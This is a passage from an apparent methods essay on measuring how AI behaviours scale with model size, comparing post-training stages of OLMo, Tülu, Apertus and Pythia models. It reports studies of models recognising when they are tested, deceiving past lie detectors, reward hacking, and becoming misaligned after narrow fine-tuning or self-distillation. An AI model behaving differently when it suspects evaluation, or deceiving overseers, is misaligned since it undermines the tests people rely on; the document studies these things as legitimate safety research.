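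The 1B and 32B models are the better-matched pair because they share both changes, and their safety scores do change order during post-training. The 32B model is 0.6 points ahead after SFT and 2.0 ahead after DPO, but 1.7 behind in the final models. The slope of a straight line through the corrected scores for all four sizes also changes sign, from 0.5 points per tenfold increase in size after SFT and 1.1 after DPO to −0.6 in the final models.

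The reversal happens during RLVR, which lowered the safety score of every model. The two trained with PPO lost 0.4 and 0.6 points, while the two trained with GRPO lost 2.3 and 6.0. Four models are too few to tell whether GRPO erodes safety more in general, whether it does so mainly in large models, or whether the new data and settings are responsible.

If the newer recipe added one logit to a behaviour at 1B and 32B and size had no effect, the confounding formula would give a fitted slope of only −0.19, because the two models with the newer recipe are at opposite ends of the size range and their effects partly cancel. But the two middle sizes would differ from the two ends, producing a false peak or dip. The final safety scores peak at 7B, rising from 87.6 at 1B to 93.3, then falling to 89.7 and 85.9 at the two larger sizes. This could be an effect of size, but the change of recipe would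 produce the same shape.

*Olmo 3* also reports a decline from 7B to 32B. On its own safety tests, the final OLMo 2 models score 91.1 at 7B and 84.2 at 32B, a gap of 6.9 points compared with 7.4 in the corrected scores above. A testing error is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but a difference in training is still a likely cause.

The base models also differ. The 1B model had a single midtraining run of 50 billion tokens, with no averaging. Ai2 reports 6, 6.5 and 7 trillion tokens in different documents for the 32B model's pretraining. The 1B model trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter and the 32B model on about 200.

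### Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1

Tülu 3 covers a 50-fold range of sizes, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Because it starts from Meta's base models, it also avoids the influence that Meta's 405B model had on the company's smaller assistants.

OLMo 2 borrowed its three-stage post-training recipe from Tülu 3. Both use on-policy preference data, which therefore differ between model sizes. Tülu 3 is built on Llama, whose pretraining data are not public, so researchers can inspect only its post-training.

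Ai2 switched to GRPO for Tülu 3.1 at 8B. Comparing Tülu 3.1 8B with Tülu 3 70B would therefore change both the reinforcement learning method and the size, as happens in OLMo 2.

Tülu 3 8B and 70B are close to the matched pair needed to explain the refusal gap that Liu and Chu found in Llama 3.1, so researchers could repeat Liu and Chu's test on them without training any new models.

### OLMo 3 and 3.1

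OLMo 3 has two sizes, 7B and 32B, and two main kinds of assistant. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. The two sizes documented in *Olmo 3* match each other more closely than the OLMo 2 sizes do, partly by accident.

| | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 5.9 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Training on long documents | 50 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
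| SFT prompts, Think | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 |
| SFT prompts about safety, Think | 89,642 | 86,224 |
| Authors of the preference answers, Think | Qwen3-32B (preferred), Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) | The same |
| Reinforcement learning prompts, Think | About 105,000, filtered with the 7B model | The same mixture |

The SFT sets differ by 0.6% because Ai2 filtered the data again before training the 32B model. It removed answers in which the assistant identified itself as another developer's model, along with irrelevant requests. This filtering removed 3.8% of the safety prompts, which is a small difference, but a study of refusals should record it.

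The preference data for the Think models make it easier to compare model sizes. Other developers' models wrote both answers in each pair, so the answers do not depend on which OLMo model is being trained. However, Ai2 still searched for the best learning rate and amount of data at this stage. It also publishes a separate preference dataset for each size, so a researcher should check how much the two datasets overlap.

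For reinforcement learning, Ai2 had the 7B model attempt each prompt eight times and removed the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. Ai2 then reused the filtered set for the 32B model to save time and compute. Both sizes therefore get the same prompts, but the prompts were chosen to be hard for the 7B model.

The larger model doesn't learn from all of them, because of how GRPO works. In Ai2's version, each attempt is scored by its advantage,

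A = r − (average r of the group)

where r is the attempt's reward and the group consists of all attempts at the same prompt. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Ai2's software discards such groups and draws new prompts. With a success rate of p and G attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

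When a model attempts a prompt 16 times and solves it half of the time on average, the results almost always include both successes and failures. The chance of such a mixed result falls to 56% for a prompt it solves 95% of the time, and to 15% for one it solves 99% of the time. Two models given the same prompt list can therefore train on quite different parts of it.

The length of training also varies. The original 32B Think model had 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Ai2 later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1 32B Think. There is no 3.1 version of the 7B Think model, and the only 32B Instruct model belongs to the 3.1 release.

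These are the safety scores at each stage:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 (version 3), 83.6 (version 3.1) |
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (version 3.1) | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Among the Think models, the direction of the apparent size effect depends on the version of the 32B model. OLMo 3 32B Think is 1.9 points less safe than the 7B, while OLMo 3.1 32B Think is 12.9 points safer. The slopes are −0.1 and +1.1 logits per tenfold increase in size, respectively. Both 32B versions have the same base model, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning prompts, so the difference comes from continuing the reinforcement learning run. The two names are easy to confuse in a results table, and choosing the newer model would create a strong size trend.

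Among the Instruct models, the 32B is ahead of the 7B by 2.6 points after SFT, behind by 1.0 after DPO and ahead by 1.9 at the end. *Olmo 3* reports standard deviations across repeated tests of the same model for 14 benchmarks, ranging from 0.16 to 1.48 points, but not for safety. If safety scores had a standard deviation of 0.88, like those on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, the gap between one test run of the 32B and the published three-run average of the 7B would have a standard deviation of about 1.0. The gap after DPO could then easily be noise, while the one after SFT probably would not be. These figures again leave out variation between training runs.

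OLMo 3 has two kinds of assistant at two sizes, which is the smallest grid that can estimate d, the difference between the slopes of two recipes. The final safety scores give an Instruct slope of +0.3 logits, which is 0.4 above the Think slope if the 32B Think model is version 3 and 0.8 below it if the model is version 3.1. The comparison isn't clean with either version, because Ai2 starts Instruct training from the Think SFT model and the Instruct preference data include a wider mix of answers. But both kinds of assistant share a base model at each size, which few other families offer.

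OLMo 3 comes closer than OLMo 2 to a size ladder post-trained with a single recipe, but it has only two sizes. Their reinforcement learning was unequal, but Ai2 released checkpoints from within the 32B run, so researchers can choose one that matches the 7B model in steps or reward.

### Apertus and Nemotron

Some other developers now publish post-training recipes. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully open family of 8- and 70-billion-parameter models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. The developers release the data and a checkpoint for each stage. The stages come in a different order from Ai2's, with reinforcement learning before DPO.

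The two sizes share an architecture, but their training differs in several ways. Both started from Apertus 1.0 models trained on 15 trillion tokens. The 8B then trained on about 4 trillion more, and the 70B on about 2 trillion more. For DPO, the 8B used only pairs generated during training, while the 70B also used pairs prepared in advance.

Only the 8B model then went through charter alignment, a final stage in which the model learns from its own outputs, guided by a published statement of values. This stage is the one aimed most directly at propensities, so comparing the two final models would confuse its effect with the effect of size. The 8B model's DPO checkpoint is a better match for the final 70B model, although the preference data still differ.

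NVIDIA has also published recipes for Nemotron 3, which needs the same line-by-line check before anyone treats it as a size ladder. A related model, Nemotron-Cascade-8B, has public checkpoints after SFT and after training on human preferences. It starts from the Qwen3 8B base model, so researchers can compare NVIDIA's post-training with Qwen's distillation on the same base, but only at that size.

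### Tracing suspicion of being tested through OLMo 3

Stage checkpoints are most useful for finding out when a behaviour appears. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that OLMo 3.1 32B Think expresses it nearly twice as often as the original OLMo 3 version. The two models differ only in the length of their reinforcement learning, so researchers examined the released checkpoints to see how the rate changed.

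Each checkpoint generated eight replies to each of the same 444 prompts, which were drawn from five sets of harmful requests. Another model judged whether the written reasoning explicitly raised the possibility that the request was a test. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of coherent chains of reasoning did so. The rate rose sharply with SFT, fell with DPO and then rose about 1.5-fold during RLVR. On Fortress, the set with the most realistic prompts, it rose 2- to 2.5-fold during RLVR.

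The published training data help to explain the rise at SFT. For 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and preference data, the researchers checked how often the training answers themselves voiced suspicion:

| Answers | Written by | Share that voice suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| DPO, preferred | Qwen3-32B | 8% |
| DPO, rejected | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6% |

OLMo probably learned to voice suspicion by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Both OLMo 3 sizes imitate almost the same answers, so in a study of size, a difference between them after SFT may reflect how well each one copies those answers, as with the distilled Qwen3 models.

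The fall at DPO is harder to explain. DPO trains the model on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, not on how common a feature is overall, and here the preferred answers voice suspicion more often. Seeing fewer suspicious answers than in SFT therefore wouldn't explain the fall.

In a simplified calculation, DPO makes the model voice suspicion more often, as expected. The calculation assumes that the model can change only how often it voices suspicion, and that the two answers in a pair voice it independently. Only the preferred answer voices suspicion in 0.08 × 0.984, or 7.9%, of pairs, and only the rejected answer does in 0.92 × 0.016, or 1.5%. The other pairs don't affect the result. The DPO loss is then lowest when the log-odds of voicing suspicion are ln(7.9 / 1.5) / β, or about 1.7 / β, above those of the SFT model. Other features of the answers, perhaps their length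 or style, must therefore have pushed the rate down. Only about 6% of the preference prompts concern safety, so the cause may lie in the other 94%.

No similar check is possible for RLVR. The prompts and rewards are public, but Ai2 did not release the model's attempts, which are the text it learned from.

Suspicion can inflate safety scores. Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in replies that voiced suspicion. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, since a blatant request makes both suspicion and refusal more likely. The tracing study therefore compared replies to the same Fortress prompt and found that the remaining gap varied a lot between checkpoints and seemed to grow during RLVR.

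OLMo's safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 between versions 3 and 3.1, but the model states suspicion too rarely to explain the rise. Even if 6% of replies stated it and each of those was 18 percentage points more likely to be a refusal, the score would rise by only about 1 point. Unstated suspicion could add to this, but it wouldn't appear in the transcripts.

### The same stages at two sizes

The tracing study isolates the effect of stage, since it follows a single 32B model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured the same behaviour at every stage of both OLMo 3 sizes. They sampled three replies to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty test, and had GPT-5.4 rate them for signs of evaluation awareness on a scale from 0 to 3. These are the percentages of replies rated above zero:

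| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The 32B model's replies express suspicion of being tested slightly less often than the 7B's after SFT, a difference within sampling error, and nearly twice as often at the end of post-training. The final gap of 2.9 points is about five standard errors if all 3,000 replies are independent, and still about three if the three replies to a prompt always agree. The final models therefore differ on this test, but that alone doesn't establish that evaluation awareness grows with size. Unequal training could produce the same gap, since extra reinforcement learning raises the rate within the 32B model.

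Heidari and colleagues found that DPO lowered the rate in the 7B model but not in the 32B, whereas the tracing study found a sharp fall at 32B. The two studies used different prompts and judges. Most of the replies Heidari and colleagues counted were rated only "weak or ambiguous", while the tracing study required an explicit statement. A fall after DPO may therefore be specific to harmful requests or to explicit statements of suspicion.

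Heidari and colleagues also computed the direction in each model's internal activity that separates prompts announcing an evaluation from prompts announcing a real user. The base models already show some separation. SFT changes the direction noticeably, but later stages hardly change it. The cosine similarity between the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints is at least 0.998, where 1 means identical. Those later stages do change how often the 32B model voices suspicion. On individual prompts, the internal signal barely predicts whether a model will voice suspicion, so it can't replace the behavioural measurement.

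Most research with stage checkpoints still uses one size per family. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B through their training stages to study how post-training changes the way models use their internal representations. *Coopshift* (2026) uses 21 checkpoints from seven training lineages, including OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, to study cooperation between models. With either design, researchers can attribute a change to a stage and test whether it recurs across recipes. Repeating these studies on OLMo 3 32B, Apertus 1.5 70B and Tülu 3 70B would require no new training and would show whether the same stage has the same effect in a larger model.

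## Training a post-trained ladder of one's own

Comparing two model sizes can show that a behaviour differs between them, but not the shape of a trend. A researcher who wants to study one post-training recipe at five or more sizes will usually have to apply it to public base models. The steps are to choose the base models, hold the training data constant, choose a rule for the training settings at each size, train each model with several seeds, check that every model follows instructions, and only then measure the propensity.

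Developers have built such ladders before. In 2022 Google released Flan-T5, five models of 80 million to 11 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same collection of more than 1,800 tasks. BigScience, an international research collaboration, also used a shared collection of tasks to fine-tune BLOOMZ, which covers 46 languages and comes in six sizes from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. In 2023 the software company Databricks made its Dolly models by fine-tuning Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on about 15,000 instructions and answers written by its employees.

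These ladders are of little use for today's propensity questions. Most of the fine-tuning data for Flan-T5 and BLOOMZ consists of benchmark tasks reworded as instructions, and many of the answers are only a word or a sentence long. The models therefore had little opportunity to learn to act as an assistant that might flatter or mislead a user. The Dolly models learned to answer requests, but the largest is only about four times the size of the smallest. None of these models had preference training or reinforcement learning, and their base models are weak by current standards.

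### Choosing base models and data

A ladder should start from base models, because a released assistant has already been through its developer's post-training. Pythia has the best-controlled pretraining, and its eight sizes total 24.7 billion parameters, but its 2,048-token context window rules out long reasoning and most agent tasks. The five Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters total about 26 billion, so they take nearly the same compute to train, and they are far more capable. However, nobody outside Alibaba can check their pretraining data, which may contain different amounts of assistant-like text at different sizes. Pythia is therefore suited to studying how training text produces a tendency, and Qwen2.5 to studying tendencies that a model needs some skill to act on.

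The simplest choice of data is one public set of examples, in one fixed order, for every size. Outsiders can train on public data in a fixed order even with large models. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a Hugging Face release by cbai-eval-awareness, repeats the first 100 steps of Ai2's SFT recipe for a 32-billion-parameter model, with the same code and data order, and includes a checkpoint every 25 steps.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used Ai2's public post-training data, with 2.15 million conversations for SFT and then 270,000 preference pairs for DPO. The safety examples in this data mostly concern dangerous requests and toxic language, not deception or power-seeking. One of the paper's models became slightly more inclined to choose misaligned actions after this training. The gap in the data is partly an advantage for a ladder, because few examples train directly against the behaviours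 a researcher is likely to measure.

Training on the same data can still affect models of different sizes differently. A small model trained to imitate answers containing facts it doesn't know may learn to state things confidently whether or not they are true. This is another reason to check what each model knows before counting falsehoods, as KnownLieBench does.

### What the ladder costs

The 6ND formula for training compute also gives the cost of SFT. Suppose that D, the number of training tokens, is 1.9 billion, for example two passes over 940,000 examples that average about 1,000 tokens. All eight Pythia sizes together then need

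6 × (24.7 × 10^9) × (1.9 × 10^9) = 2.8 × 10^20 operations

An H100, the Nvidia GPU that Ai2 used, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training. The whole ladder therefore takes about 200 H100-hours, or $400 at the price of $2 an hour that *Olmo 3* assumes. DPO adds only about 36 H100-hours, given 260,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens each and 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, because the frozen reference model also has to process the answers.

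Real runs take somewhat more GPU time than the formula gives. Each SFT run of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Think model used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 H100-hours, while the formula gives 6,000. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 H100-hours for pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model, compared with 15,800 by the formula. A budget of 300 H100-hours for the SFT ladder is therefore safer than 200.

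Reinforcement learning for reasoning models takes far more compute. Ai2's first run for OLMo 3 32B Think took about five days on 224 GPUs, and the continuation that produced version 3.1 took another 21 days.

| Training | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| DPO on all eight Pythia sizes | 36 |
| SFT on all eight Pythia sizes, 1.9 billion tokens | 200 |
| SFT on all eight sizes with as many tokens as OLMo 3 7B Think had (45.4 billion) | 4,700 |
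| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3 7B Think, one pass with Ai2's faster software | 6,700 |
| Pretraining one 6.9-billion-parameter model | 20,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3 32B Think, first run | 27,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, continuation to OLMo 3.1 | 113,000 |

The two 32B reinforcement learning runs together cost about 700 times as much as the SFT ladder. Most of that cost comes from generating attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. A model generates tokens one after another, which leaves most of a GPU idle, and the 6ND formula does not account for this idle capacity. In a benchmark that Ai2 ran on older GPUs, generation used only about 1% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, even after the software had become more than three times as fast.

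Reinforcement learning takes much less compute when replies are short. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 405 billion parameters on a single machine with eight H100s. They stored the frozen parameters at 4-bit precision and trained only LoRA adapters. At 70 billion parameters, they compared 4-bit with higher precision and found the same deception rates.

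A small research group can run SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on short replies, but not reinforcement learning on long reasoning or new pretraining runs. This is a problem for research on scheming, because Apollo Research expects the pressure to scheme to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks.

### The settings, and why the optimiser matters

The default is to use the same training settings at every size. Research on emergent misalignment shows how much the results can depend on those settings. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing code with hidden security holes, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Several groups have studied whether it changes with model size, and their results conflict.

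In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They made two versions of each model, one trained on 5,400 examples of insecure code and the other on secure code. Each version was trained for 43 steps, and a scaling rule set the learning rate for each model. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect of training on insecure code is the difference in score between the two versions of a model.

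The correlation between size and effect was 0.67 with GPT-4o included at an estimated 200 billion parameters. The correlation came mainly from the models above 200 billion parameters, since the smallest models showed almost no effect. When the bad task was reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

In a 2026 post about work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reports nearly the opposite. They tested 12 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 270 million to 235 billion parameters, and all those above a billion had roughly the same rate of misalignment. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters to reduce training error, mattered most. Their main experiment crossed four Qwen3 sizes with four optimisers, four datasets and two batch sizes. Misalignment rates differed by a factor of seven between optimisers,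 with Muon preserving alignment best and Lion worst.

Runs with the same training loss still differed in misalignment depending on the optimiser, so the difference isn't just that some optimisers train the model more thoroughly. Part of the explanation is how each optimiser spreads its changes over the LoRA adapter. Adam, the usual choice, and Lion concentrate them in a few directions, while Muon spreads them almost evenly. A penalty that forced Adam to spread its changes removed all the misalignment caused by insecure code and barely raised the training loss. This isn't the whole mechanism, because the same penalty made plain stochastic gradient descent worse.

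Overtraining could explain some of the disagreement about size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appears after a model has learned the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 and was still aligned. If larger models learn the task sooner, training every model for 43 steps overtrains the larger ones more. Jason also found more misalignment at lower training loss. Comparing saved checkpoints at equal task performance would show how much of the size trend remains.

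Evidence from a single model family can also confound size with training method. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which, after medical training, Qwen3-32B was misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B at most 9%. But Qwen distilled the 8B model and trained the 32B with reinforcement learning.

A ladder should use one optimiser throughout and repeat at least two sizes with a second one. Researchers can easily break this rule by accident. In full fine-tuning, Adam stores two extra numbers for every parameter and Lion only one, so they may switch to Lion for a model that doesn't quite fit in memory. Suppose a behaviour occurs 5% of the time with the first optimiser and 35% with the second, a difference of 2.3 logits. If only the largest of the six dense Qwen3 models used the second optimiser, the confounding formula gives a false slope of about 0.95 logits per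 tenfold increase in size.

### Several seeds at every size

Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model with two seeds. Only two of the 12 open models were significantly misaligned on both, and three more were on one seed but not the other:

| Model | Parameters | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
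| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The standard deviation between seeds for these five models is about 0.7 points, as large as the average effect in the smallest model. A study with one seed per model could have reported that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model is or isn't susceptible, depending on the seed.

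The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. If seeds acted independently on each model, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five only one time in 16. This is weak evidence that a seed may have some effect that all models share, for instance by setting the order of the examples. Using the same seeds at every size lets any shared effect cancel out of the slope.

Each additional seed takes more compute as model size grows, and the 12-billion-parameter model accounts for almost half the compute for the Pythia ladder. Five seeds at every size would take about 1,000 H100-hours, while five seeds up to 2.8 billion parameters and two at the larger sizes would take about 540. With the second option, however, the averages would be least certain for the largest models, which strongly influence the slope.

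### Checking that each model follows instructions

A model that cannot follow instructions produces meaningless propensity scores. IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, is a reasonable first test. The fully post-trained models of Tice and colleagues scored 61% or 62%, while OLMo 3 7B Instruct scored 82% at the same stage. OLMo had similar post-training data, but more than ten times as much pretraining and an earlier round of SFT on reasoning. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had even less pretraining than the models of Tice and colleagues, so it would probably do no better, and the smallest Pythia models would do far worse.

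The researcher should set a minimum score before looking at any propensity results and report any size that scores below it as untested. Choosing the cut-off afterwards would let them drop whichever model doesn't fit the trend. A strict minimum leaves fewer sizes to compare, so a study on Pythia might keep only the largest three or four.

Automatic scores miss some failures. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, began nearly every reply with "Unfortunately" after training. Many of these replies were truthful, but the model seemed to have learned a phrase that earned reward regardless of content. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used a judge model to check for nonsensical or endlessly repeated answers and discarded any model that gave them more than 5% of the time. It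 is also worth spending an hour reading fifty replies from each model.

### Measuring levels and measuring change

The last step is to measure the propensity, either as a final rate or as a change from each model's starting point. The choice matters in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who measured final rates. They trained five Llama 3 models and six Qwen3 models with SFT and reinforcement learning on conversations in which the model could hide sensitive information from the user. In the preference data, a simulated careless labeller favoured lies that a lie detector had missed.

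Every model was trained on the same data for the same number of passes, with the same learning rates and batch sizes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also adjusted the penalty during training to keep each model at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from its own SFT checkpoint. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of replies that were deceptive and went undetected fell from 34% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Between these two models, the slope is about −0.44 logits per tenfold increase in size.

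This decline doesn't establish that larger models are less inclined to deceive, because the rate counts only undetected lies and detectors tended to work better on larger models. The 405B result comes from a single seed. The five Llama assistants came from different releases, including a 70B model from Llama 3.3, so their earlier post-training differed. Larger models were already less deceptive after SFT, before reinforcement learning began. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this starting level predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. For most detector settings, that preference was flat or grew with model size, and growth would tend to raise the rate in larger models.

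Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how models change when they are repeatedly trained on their own answers. In each round, a model answers requests with an extra cue in its prompt and is then trained to give the same answers without the cue. The updated model generates the answers for the next round. The training set was 20 harmful requests that every model initially refused, and the cue was the word "Excellent". After several rounds, Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, up from 31%. When the cue was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

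Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the "Excellent" experiment on all six dense Qwen3 sizes. Because the smaller models were more compliant to begin with, they plotted the change in each model's compliance from its own baseline. The change grew with size; it was negative for the 0.6B model and reached +64 percentage points on SORRY-Bench for the 32B. The researchers suggest that an added cue shifts a larger model's token probabilities more, giving that model a stronger training signal.

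An equation makes clear what subtracting the starting level achieves. Let the log-odds before the treatment be a + b·log₁₀(N) + c·P, as before, and let the treatment add t + u·log₁₀(N) + v·P. The change is then

change = t + u·log₁₀(N) + v·P

The terms b and c, which represent existing differences between the models, drop out. But v remains, because a model with different post-training may also react differently to the same treatment. In the Qwen3 experiment, P is 1 only for the 32B model, so its large change could come from its size or from its reinforcement learning.

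There is direct evidence that v can be large. Schreiber and Goldstein measured an average effect of 3.74 in DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.82 in its base model, which has the same number of parameters. Across their models, those that started out better aligned deteriorated more, even after controlling for size. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can predict its alignment scores on individual questions afterwards. The subtraction therefore does not remove all of the starting model's influence.

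A ceiling on compliance can also make the change rise with size even when the final models behave identically. If every model ends at 95% compliance, a small one that started at 60% gains 35 points and a large one that started at 30% gains 65. Converting to log-odds doesn't help, because the starting points still differ. The ceiling probably explains some of the trend in the Qwen3 models, although it can't explain why compliance fell in the smallest. The trend also seems to have reached its limit at the top of the range, where the 14B model rose 66 points, from 31% to 97%. A study should therefore report the starting rate, the final rate and the change.

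The choice of final checkpoint also affects comparisons between sizes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the round with the highest misalignment on a validation set, so the amount of training may differ between sizes. This measures how misaligned each model can get rather than how much it changes under a fixed amount of training.

It is better to compare a treated model with a control than with the starting model. The control is the same size and gets equally long but harmless training, as in the secure-code runs. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning alone raised harmful response rates by 6.5%, and comparing with a control removes that effect as well. In a ladder built from base models, every size would first go through the same SFT, and each SFT checkpoint would then be trained into a treated version and a control. None of the models would have had their developer's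 post-training, so the largest known source of v would be gone.

### Two experiments that still need a ladder

Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI systems makes models misbehave. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on another 50 billion, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most of the AI-related text removed. Two more were trained with about 1% extra synthetic documents about AI systems facing a dilemma. The AI systems chose the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's. The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions that each offered one aligned and one misaligned action, presenting each question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders.

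These are the percentages of misaligned choices by the base models:

| Pretraining text about AI | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra misaligned examples | 51 | 40 |
| Extra aligned examples | 9 | 6 |

The effect of the aligned examples carried over to questions that no document had covered, so the model had not just memorised answers. The effect also partly survived post-training. After SFT and DPO, and with a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with extra aligned examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The misaligned examples had no such lasting effect, and the model trained on extra misaligned examples ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues trained one seed per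 condition at one size, and they leave open how the effects scale.

OpenAI tried the idea on a larger scale in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), using three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens from the aligned documents of Tice and colleagues, one on the same number of tokens from the misaligned documents, and one on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

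The three versions ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but with smaller gaps. On most chat tests, the versions with aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. Average scores did not differ significantly on agent tasks, which included tests for covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems. Further reinforcement learning affected the chat and agent results more than the documents did.

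OpenAI's experiment doesn't establish that the effect fades in larger models, because other features of the experiment could also have weakened it. The experiment used far fewer synthetic tokens than the main models of Tice and colleagues, added them only after pretraining, included reinforcement learning, and had the model reason before it answered. OpenAI also doesn't give the model's size, so its result can't be placed precisely on a size axis. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* varied model size and found no effect below a certain size, which makes a simple decline with size less likely.

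A ladder could separate these explanations without new pretraining. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents at the end, in one billion tokens of continued training, half of them synthetic. After post-training, this model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. Repeating this on all eight Pythia sizes would take about 100 H100-hours per condition, plus about 410 for SFT on the four billion tokens they used. Pretraining every size from scratch would take about 72,000 H100-hours per condition. The documents and test questions are public, so the main obstacle is the last stage of OpenAI's version. Long reinforcement learning at every size would take many times more compute than everything before it.

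## Fitting a trend from few sizes and judging published ones

Even a perfectly matched ladder has only a handful of models, and a line fitted to so few points can be steep by chance. Researchers currently disagree about whether larger models are better at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that this ability follows a power law in model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) sampled two model families more densely and found no such law. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models and concluded that instruction tuning matters more than size. The disagreement comes partly from small samples and partly from measuring different things.

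### The standard error of a slope

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's size and y the log-odds of some behaviour. After fitting a straight line, let s be the typical distance of the models from it, in logits. The standard error of the slope is

s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of x. The 95% interval extends on either side of the slope by this amount times a factor from Student's t distribution. The factor is 2.45 for eight models, 2.78 for six and 12.7 for three. It grows so quickly because a few points also give a poor estimate of s.

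With s = 0.5 logits, the families discussed so far would give these intervals:

| Family | Number of sizes | √Σ(x − x̄)² | 95% interval, logits per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 8 | 2.05 | ±0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 1.86 | ±0.7 |
| Qwen3, dense | 6 | 1.40 | ±1.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 5 | 1.61 | ±1.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 4 | 1.10 | ±1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 1.21 | ±5.3 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 0.47 | Cannot be estimated |

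A scatter of 0.5 logits is realistic, because the five Qwen2.5 models in Liu and Chu's study of social bias lie about 0.43 logits from the line fitted to them.

These intervals are wide. Suppose a behaviour occurs 10% of the time in a small Qwen3 model and the fitted slope is zero. With an interval of ±1.0 logit, a model ten times larger might show it anywhere from 4% to 23% of the time. A study of those six models would have an 80% chance of detecting a trend only if the true slope were about 1.3 logits, enough to raise the rate from 10% to 29%. Most such studies will therefore probably find no significant trend, even if one exists.

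Two sizes give no estimate of error, because a line fits any two points exactly and leaves no scatter to measure. A researcher could take s from another family, but with s = 0.5 the interval for OLMo 3 would still be ±2.1 logits.

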